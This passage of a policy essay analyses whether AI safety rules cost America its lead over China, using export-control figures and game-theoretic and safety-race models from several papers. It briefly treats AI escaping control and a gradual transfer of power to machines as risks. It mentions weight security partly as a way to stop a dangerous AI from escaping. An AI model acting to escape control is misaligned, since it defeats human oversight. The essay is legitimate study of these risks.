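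His example from medicine is more useful for thinking about licenses. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in recent years, after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and set deadlines. This suggests that how long a license takes depends heavily on the agency's staffing and procedures. But even 9.9 months is longer than America's lead over China, so an AI license that required developers to stop work during a review of that length would support premise 3.

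### China's own rules

China has regulated AI more heavily than the United States the whole time its companies were catching up. It began in 2021 with rules on content recommendation algorithms, and then restricted deepfakes. In 2023 it issued rules on generative AI that require developers to register their models and test them before release. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and a model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Sheehan argues that these rules are much more burdensome than anything in Trump's order, and that Chinese companies largely caught up anyway.

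China's rules caused delays in 2023, including about six months for Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot, according to Abiri. Sheehan says they also led some companies to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial uses. Approvals then became much faster. Eleven companies had permission by early September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Sheehan attributes some of this to a Chinese policy of making rules "small, fast, flexible". Officials issued narrow rules on specific problems, worked out the details with companies, and met developers often to learn about the technology.

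One reply is that China's rules restrict what a model tells the public, not how capable it can be. A laboratory can train its next model while officials test the current one's answers about Tiananmen Square. This limits what the United States can learn from China's example, but disclosure and testing laws like SB 53 don't restrict capability either. China's experience is therefore decent evidence that a country can test models before release and still advance quickly. It doesn't show how caps on compute would affect progress, because China has never imposed one on itself.

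Two other reasons for caution are stronger. Chinese companies could copy American models while their own were waiting for approval, which a country in the lead cannot do. China might also have caught up faster without the rules. Sheehan does not claim that regulation helped, and says that money, talent and computing power matter far more than policy. He also accepts that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year. His remaining point is that China caught up rapidly under strict rules, which refutes the claim that binding AI rules always ruin a country's industry.

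### Chip exports and the charge of inconsistency

Export controls affect America's lead far more than safety laws do. Alexander uses the Institute for Progress's projections of the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington also allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China. The table converts these ratios into months with the formula used for compute limits, and includes domestic rules for comparison.

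| Policy | Change in America's compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing laws | From 10 times to 9.9 | About a day and a half |
| The same, with audits and chip tracking | From 10 times to 9.8 | About three days |
| A 10 percent cut in American compute | From 10 times to 9 | About two weeks |
| Halving American compute | From 10 times to 5 | About three months |
| Smuggling at its usual rate | From 31 times to 10 | About five months |
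| Open sales of advanced chips to China | From 10 times to 2 | About seven and a half months |

The last two rows are rougher than the others. They cover only chips added in a single year, so the full loss would appear only if the same ratio held until it applied to all the chips each country owns. They also depend on China buying what America offers, and in January 2026 Beijing told its companies to hold off buying. Even so, correcting for these problems would not close the gap between three days and seven months. Anthropic also attributes part of the democracies' lead in compute to export controls, though it has lobbied for tighter ones.

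In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses David Sacks and other opponents of safety rules of inconsistency for supporting chip exports to China. Defenders of exports argue that they keep China dependent on American technology, and that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Abiri, who favors regulation, agrees about scarcity and cites DeepSeek's success with restricted chips. Alexander replies that Chinese models use compute no more efficiently than American ones. He adds that people who make the scarcity argument never apply it at home. If a chip shortage made Chinese companies stronger, expensive safety rules should make American companies stronger in the same way.

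Because the lead depends on the ratio between the two countries' compute, a government can offset the effect of a domestic rule by reducing the rival's supply. A rule that reduces American developers' compute by 2 percent leaves the lead unchanged if better enforcement against chip smuggling reduces Chinese developers' compute by the same percentage. When Alexander wrote, the agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling had about $50 million a year to spend on it. A politician who wanted both safety rules and a lead could ask for more money for that agency, and the lead would probably grow overall.

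### Rules that could protect a lead

Some safety rules might directly preserve America's lead. Nearly all the frontier AI frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* require developers to protect their models' weights from unauthorized access. Safety advocates want this partly to stop a dangerous AI from escaping, but the same protections would keep out Chinese spies. A single stolen model could shorten America's lead by several months. Tracking where chips go would help governments verify a future treaty and, in the meantime, make smuggling harder.

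A rule's benefit depends on what it makes companies do. SB 53 requires them to describe their security, and a company with weak security can meet that requirement by describing it accurately. Disclosure can also help a rival. Brookings worried that the Commerce Department's proposed rule could expose proprietary technology. The department promised to keep companies' disclosures confidential, but a government file on how every frontier laboratory protects its models would be an attractive target for spies.

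Regulation could also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher regulation. Alexander compares this to aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thinks even a small AI disaster could cause a panic. If a disaster would lead Congress to halt frontier development for six months, a rule that shortened America's lead by three days would need to lower the chance of such a disaster by about 1.6 percentage points to make up the loss on average. Nobody has measured how much testing laws reduce that chance, so they might shorten the lead by a few days or preserve several weeks of it.

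## Prisoner's dilemma, trust dilemma or neither

The inequality Δp × C > H, which compares the danger of being overtaken with the harm a rule prevents, treats the rival's behavior as fixed. But each government has to guess what the other will do, and its choice may change the other's. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, can show when racing is the better choice. The most troubling version of the race argument also comes from game theory. In it, both countries would prefer no race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

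### Why racing can dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this version, which they later reject, as a matrix. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is the home country's payoff.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Home races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the home country gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the home country gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is a dominant strategy because it is better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

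A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is the only one in this matrix, because either side could gain a point by abandoning mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but they would both be better off if both stayed silent. Trust doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by cheating even a partner it trusts completely. An agreement works only if something removes that gain.

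"Restraint" here means slowing down enough to affect who wins. A country can require incident reports and still be racing in this sense, because such rules delay it by only days.

### Adding a shared danger

The numbers above represent the race as its proponents see it. The following extension is an illustration that does not come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper. Suppose each country that races imposes an expected loss of L on both countries, because a loss of control would hurt both wherever it started. Each country's payoff then falls by L if one races and by 2L if both do.

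| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home restrains | 3, 3 | −L, 4 − L |
| Home races | 4 − L, −L | 2 − 2L, 2 − 2L |

The home country now loses L points by racing, whatever the rival does. It gains 1 point by racing if the rival restrains and 2 points if the rival races. If L is below 1, racing still dominates and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If L is above 2, restraint dominates, and the country should hold back even if its rival doesn't.

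Between 1 and 2, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer the first. If the rival will restrain with probability q, the home country expects 3q − (1 − q)L from restraint and q(4 − L) + (1 − q)(2 − 2L) from racing. Restraint is at least as good when

q ≥ 2 − L.

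A government needs to be 80 percent confident that its rival will show restraint if L is 1.2, but only 20 percent confident if L is 1.8.

Premise 4, that being overtaken is worse than the harms regulation would prevent, therefore depends on the size of L. If L is below 1, the premise is true of any restraint that could make a country lose the lead, and if L is above 2, it is false. If L is between 1 and 2, the premise is true only if the rival is likely enough to race, so it depends on premise 2.

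One can turn L into a probability by deciding how bad a catastrophe would be. Racing alone is worth 4 points more than restraining alone, so someone who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as that difference would count it as a loss of 40 points. L then passes 1 if each racer adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and passes 2 if each adds 5. For someone who thinks defeat would be just as bad as catastrophe, the figures are 25 and 50 percentage points. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to race, because one of them fears Chinese domination much more.

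### Two routes to a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma by changing three numbers. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race would increase several risks: AI escaping control, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a build-up of social disruption, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Better technical control directly addresses only the first. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after this payoff is lowered.

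They next lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But it is still weakly dominant, because it never does worse than restraint and does better if the rival races. A cautious government would still race. The trust dilemma appears only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the dangers further. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much cooperation would reduce those dangers.

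They warn readers to pay attention only to the order of the numbers. The order is enough to identify the game, but the sizes determine how much trust restraint requires. With their final numbers, restraint is the better choice if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will also show restraint.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the race argument's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that a country would then have to survive three dangers to win. Its rivals would have good reason to attack its data centers before the project was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could turn it against their own government.

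In one model, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a decisive advantage and ignores the dangers that come with it. But its result depends largely on assuming that states want only security. Such a state gains little by dominating a rival that has also agreed to hold back. A government that wants outright victory, as Andreessen does, might value racing alone at more than 10. Katzke and Futerman also go too far when they say that any non-negligible chance of disaster would make both countries prefer restraint, because the expected loss still has to be larger than the expected gain.

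One of their own examples shows why. Washington believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leaving America either at China's mercy or facing a loss of control. If Washington thinks losing control itself and China building superintelligence are equally bad, it builds. It would hold back only if the chance of China building it fell below 10 percent.

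When scientists considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. A government that agreed with him would accept a much higher chance of China building advanced AI first than one that thought the two outcomes were equally bad.

### Whether a second racer makes things worse

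RAND, an American research organization, has published a model that asks similar questions with fewer numbers. In it, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

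(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

This is the inequality Δp × C > H written with different letters. The term 0.5 − x is the extra chance of being overtaken, A − B is the loss from coming second, and c is the harm that restraint prevents. If restraint would cut a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 30 percent, and first place is worth 10 more than second, c has to be above 2 for mutual restraint to be stable. If a light testing rule would cut the chance only to 49 percent, c needs to be above only 0.1. Drafting also makes restraint easier, because a follower that can copy the leader loses less by coming second.

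When c is large enough, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma. Restraint never dominates in their model, however dangerous AI is, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once its rival has accelerated, a country that slows down suffers the same harm and also loses ground.

The illustration with L assumes the opposite, that a second racer adds as much danger as the first. If it added none, the condition for restraint would change from q ≥ 2 − L to

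q ≥ 2 / (1 + L).

A government would then need to be 50 percent confident that its rival would show restraint if L were 3, and 20 percent confident if L were 9. Greater danger would still favor restraint, but it could never justify one government's restraint if its rival were certain to race.

Much of the dispute over unilateral regulation depends on this difference. A second project probably adds some danger, because it creates another chance of an accident and pressures the first project to hurry. But the added danger may be much less than the first project's, especially if the rival would soon build the same system anyway. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one, and leave the question for future work.

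If two racers were far more dangerous than one, the result could be a game of chicken. In the original game, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Similarly, each country would race if the other held back, but hold back if the other raced. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic, though mainly because their model assumes a second racer adds no danger. In chicken, a government gains by convincing its rival that it will never slow down, but if both governments commit to this, the result is disaster.

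In deadlock, both countries prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Accelerationists believe almost exactly what Abraham and colleagues call implausible, that accelerated development would benefit everyone. In their view, L is negative because each racer brings cures and growth that the whole world shares. In the illustration, the game becomes deadlock once L falls below −0.5. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic relationship between great powers more stable. If she is right, this stability would also raise the value of mutual racing.

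| Game | Best choice if the rival restrains | Best choice if the rival races | What mutual restraint would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Penalties for cheating |
| Trust dilemma | Restrain | Race | Confidence that the rival will restrain |
| Chicken | Race | Restrain | Penalties for racing while the other holds back |
| Deadlock | Race | Race | Nothing would help, since neither side wants it |
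| Restraint dominates | Restrain | Restrain | Nothing, since each side restrains anyway |

### When one side is ahead

These games treat the two countries as equals, but America is about seven months ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a leader and a laggard. Its model has four variables: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage over the loser, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Each country either races or pauses. Racing improves its chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while pausing carries no risk.

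They find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, the countries either both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The table shows the boundaries calculated from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. It gives the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. In the last column, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice.

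| World | Cost of catastrophe, equal rivals | Cost of catastrophe, clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In Subversion, the leader pauses out of self-interest, although the outcome sounds like what opponents of unilateral restraint fear. The leader would still win 62 percent of the time while pausing, and racing would add too much danger to be worth the extra chance. The laggard races because doing so raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. A country with a large enough lead might therefore be right to slow down even if its rival kept going, but the model cannot be used to determine whether Washington's seven-month lead is large enough.

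A smaller prize for winning and greater uncertainty each make a pause easier to sustain. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The 15 percent figure is a judgment by Roussel and colleagues, who draw on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were forecasting the effects of advanced AI in general, not how much danger a country adds by racing.

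The model also uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. If racing kept its speed advantage but carried only a 5 percent risk, the boundaries for equal rivals would rise to about 6.8 and 32. A government could then consider a catastrophe five times as bad as a safe win is good and still be in Preemption.

The meaning of "pause" is a bigger problem. In the formulas, one side still wins when both pause, and without any danger. That describes slow, perfectly safe development better than it describes a halt, so the results support pacing more than they support the moratorium the paper argues for. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. These are reasons to examine the assumptions, though neither makes the algebra wrong.

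### Repeated rounds and a finish line

Countries don't choose once and for all. They can watch each other and respond, which can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government promises to restrain for as long as the other does, and to race forever after a single betrayal. Game theorists call this a "grim trigger". Let δ be the weight a government gives to each round compared with the one before. In the original matrix, permanent restraint is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Cheating brings 4 once and then 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

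δ ≥ 1/2.

A government that gives next year at least half the weight of this year would therefore keep its promise. The threshold rises if cheating is hard to detect. If a government can race for two rounds before its rival notices, δ has to be at least 0.71, which is one reason verification matters.

The threat works only if there are later rounds to carry it out in. If both sides know which round is the last, nobody can punish cheating in it, so both race. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Cooperation can survive if the end date is unknown, but δ has to include the chance that the game continues. Suppose a government gives next year 80 percent of this year's weight, but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that someone will reach superintelligence before then and end the contest. Its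 effective δ is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just too low to sustain restraint.

The finish line also weakens the threat of punishment, because a side that wins a decisive advantage by cheating can stop its rival from retaliating at all. The gain from cheating in the last round would then be far larger than the single extra point in the matrix.

In Abraham and colleagues' repeated model, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if careful development pays well in the meantime. The second condition may be hard to meet, because a company with a faster AI model can start selling it long before AGI exists. But a long-lasting agreement depends on whether both countries earn more when both are careful than when both accelerate. They could if much of each side's spending in a race only cancels out the other's.

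Threats of future racing therefore work best while AGI is distant, when fewer people see any need for restraint. As AGI gets closer, the threats become less effective, but fear of an accident may grow. If that fear pushes L above 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, and each country will hold back without being threatened if it believes the other will too.

Repeating the game does not always encourage cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts with a single round in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, and so does adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs or the possibility of preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model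 includes shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

If a rival can't be punished after it wins the race, a country that relies on threats has to act before then, through sabotage or even war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This approach fits a trust dilemma well, because a country that fears an attack is more likely to hurry. It would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a reassured rival still gains by cheating.

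### What the models leave out

The result depends largely on the payoffs chosen. Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral", which is fair of the formula, but nobody can assign neutral values to A, B or c. Katzke and Futerman's payoff of 10 for mutual restraint and the racing proponents' payoff of 4 for racing alone are both opinions. The models are most useful for showing which opinions matter: how much a lone winner would gain, how much danger each racer adds, and how likely the rival is to hold back. They also reduce policy to two choices, though governments can pick any speed in between, and other models treat safety as a matter of degree.

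Countries are also not the single players that the models assume. A president who leaves office in two years may care less about punishment that would come in five, and can't promise that his successor will keep an agreement. American companies have reasons to race even if Washington would prefer restraint, and several Chinese companies want AGI more than Beijing appears to. Domestic regulation can bring a country closer to being a single player, because a government can credibly offer restraint to a rival only if it can restrain its own companies.

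Governments also act on the danger they perceive, which may be very different from the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump's revocation of that order shows that official concern can also fall. Two rivals may also perceive different levels of danger. Suppose L is really 1.5, and Washington knows it, but Beijing thinks it is 0.5. Beijing then believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. Washington's best reply is to race too, even though both countries would be better off if both held back.

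A government in that position has a reason to share evidence of danger with its rival, including evidence from accidents at its own laboratories. It gives up some secrecy, but a rival that believes the evidence is less likely to race. Chinese analysts who already distrust American warnings would probably doubt a press release from Anthropic, but they would find it harder to dismiss an experiment that Chinese researchers could repeat on their own models.

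## How competition lowers spending on safety

Developers usually decide how much time, money and computing power to shift from safety to speed, rather than simply choosing between racing and restraint. Researchers have modeled this decision in several ways. Most of the models are about companies, but much of the reasoning also applies to states, and it helps show which rules could make a race less dangerous.

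### What a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the team's enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

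Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the follower stays behind, it expects s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it then expects about s − Δ. Overtaking isn't worth it if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. With a gap of 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, its safety level rises to 0.5. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it stays behind (0.5 × 0.6) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2).

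This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives its holder time to be careful, since doubling the gap doubles the leader's safety until it reaches the cap. But halving e has the same effect. All teams in the paper share the same e, but the e in this condition is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to overtake. If the model is a fair guide, how careful American laboratories can be depends partly on how much Beijing fears an American victory.

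The leader in this model also gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it uses its whole lead to improve safety. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would not give it up for safety.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also work out what happens on average when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

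| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone's capability is public, for example, a larger field makes it more likely that the top two teams are close in capability. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

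*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make a race riskier. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more companies, they devote more of it to speed. Once the market passes a certain size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

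That gives executives a reason to warn about AI while building it, and to ask for rules that bind everyone. Andreessen compared such executives to bootleggers who want regulation because it protects their profits. The model doesn't show which of them are sincere, but it shows that an executive can ask for regulation in good faith while racing.

The paper finds that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety. In that case, limiting compute could make AGI less safe. The researchers suggest that a government might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, or start a cautious project of its own. Either would concentrate power, which is one of the things accelerationists fear most about regulation.

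The most surprising result in the table is that the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows it is almost level with a rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. But more information sometimes helps in this model. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities have a 56 percent chance of disaster, compared with 42 percent if both teams' capabilities are public.

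*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that the calming effect is more common than the earlier model suggests. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Luck also matters in real races, and the 2023 paper accounts for it, so a small sacrifice of safety improves the chance of winning only slightly. States that learn they are close together still race dangerously, but those that learn they are far apart compete less. The second effect is stronger unless small leads almost always decide the race.

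Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could ease the race or intensify it. A reliable finding that China is seven months behind and not catching up should make American developers more willing to spend time on safety, while a headline that China is "nanoseconds behind" should make them less willing.

### When rules help and when they hurt

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model in which simulated developers copy the most successful strategies. Developers who skip safety precautions work m times as fast as careful ones, but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out all their gains.

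When the finish line is close, the final prize matters far more than any profits along the way. Two careful developers share the prize at normal speed. Two careless ones reach it m times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They are better off being careful if 1 > (1 − p)m, or

p > 1 − 1/m.

Carefulness spreads by imitation only if the risk is higher still:

p > 1 − 1/(3m).

The second threshold is higher because a careless developer finishes before a careful one and takes the whole prize. If skipping safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers are careful without regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all do better if they were careful, but imitation makes them careless, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, regulation only delays the benefits of AI.

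When the AI race will take a long time to win, careful developers dominate even in some cases where taking more risks would leave everyone better off. Han and his co-authors recommend encouraging risk in those cases. Accelerationists could fairly cite this as a model in which safety rules do harm.

The 33 percent threshold is so high because the model counts only developers' losses. A careless developer loses its own winnings, and "social welfare" means the developers' average payoff. When Han and his co-authors let setbacks spread to other developers, the thresholds for a close finish stay the same, but the model still leaves out harm to people outside the race. Few people would accept a 30 percent chance of a disaster that killed bystanders just because the winner would come out ahead on average.

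Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar middle region using a different model. Two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. It could then end both companies' profits at any moment, and the risk generally grows as the gap widens.

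Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies race, because they would earn less even if both kept pace with safety. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, it doesn't make sense for both to race forever, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps going. Between these two thresholds, the companies face a trust dilemma.

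With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because companies that keep pace with it give up less growth. Governments could slow a race by funding safety research, without imposing a speed limit.

The companies in this model care only about their own profits. If a danger is "low" by that measure, they would race even if everyone else found it intolerable.

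Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new models secret for a time L before release. A company that breaks a tacit agreement can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. With g = 0.5, six months of secrecy hides a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can survive short delays but may collapse if they are too long. Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory and report its progress would shorten the delay. In this case, information makes the race safer because it lets companies catch a rival that speeds up.

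### Three laboratories and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify how much competition speeds up development. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories in one country each decide how much of their compute to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three, and a laboratory that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

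When the three laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three to maximize their joint profits, it would take 69 months. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also ran the model with a 25 percent chance, but the research shares and months below are from the 75 percent case.

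| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe, 75% case | Catastrophe, 25% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| No advantage in finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | About 10% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% | About 8% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 4% |

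Two forces make the laboratories race, and the second and third rows each remove one of them. The laboratories are competing for the prize, and because the hazard is shared, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.

The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 percent. Ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the strength of every reason for speed, so the contest adds much more risk when the shared hazard is also present. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the 75 percent case and 44 percent in the 25 percent case.

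A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Under the common rule, one month has to reduce the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate r. For N racing laboratories, the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. Racing laboratories therefore refuse delays that would be well worth it for the industry as a whole.

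Nobody has measured κ. Gan chose the value that makes the laboratories in the model spend half their compute on research, so the model can't show that real laboratories race because of the prize. It does imply that impatience and the shared hazard wouldn't be enough to explain why laboratories would spend that much on research if they knew they faced a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

The laboratories might also race because they think the danger is much smaller. If they put the risk below about 12 percent, competition isn't needed to explain why they spend half their compute on research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though the risk during such a fast period should be higher than a general estimate.

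The common rule is also extreme. It allows only 0.06 percent of compute for capability research, which is close to a moratorium, and it adds 51 months, which is many times America's lead over China. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe in the 75 percent case is 47 percent, which is still a large improvement. But even a 12-month delay would use up most or all of America's lead if China kept going, because a national law would restrain all American companies without restraining China.

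### Why one laboratory's restraint achieves little

If only one of Gan's three laboratories adopts the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of this smaller reduction comes from the restrained laboratory's own third of the danger, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals hadn't slowed down.

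Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about leading by example. In their model, a company that credibly commits to more safety should prompt its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with the value they keep anyway, and speed up if it is small. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so rivals don't respond to a competitor that is slightly more cautious and slow down only if it is much more cautious.

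Neither result is solid enough to predict how OpenAI would respond if Anthropic paused, but both support the complaint Fitzpatrick reported from AI companies about adopting guardrails when their rivals don't.

### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the Accord doesn't slow the race at all, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

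Audits could still make development safer. Suppose they led every laboratory to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the laboratories would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. If audits made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh found that better safety research encourages restraint, but in their model a company that keeps pace with safety faces no danger. The laboratories in Gan's model are never completely safe at any speed, so they respond to added safety partly by going faster.

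A fall of 21 percentage points would be a great achievement for a voluntary agreement, so the criticism that it "does not slow the race" is narrower than it sounds. Gan also doesn't model how well the auditors would do their work. An auditor able to halt a training run could in effect limit speed, but the Accord sets no penalties.

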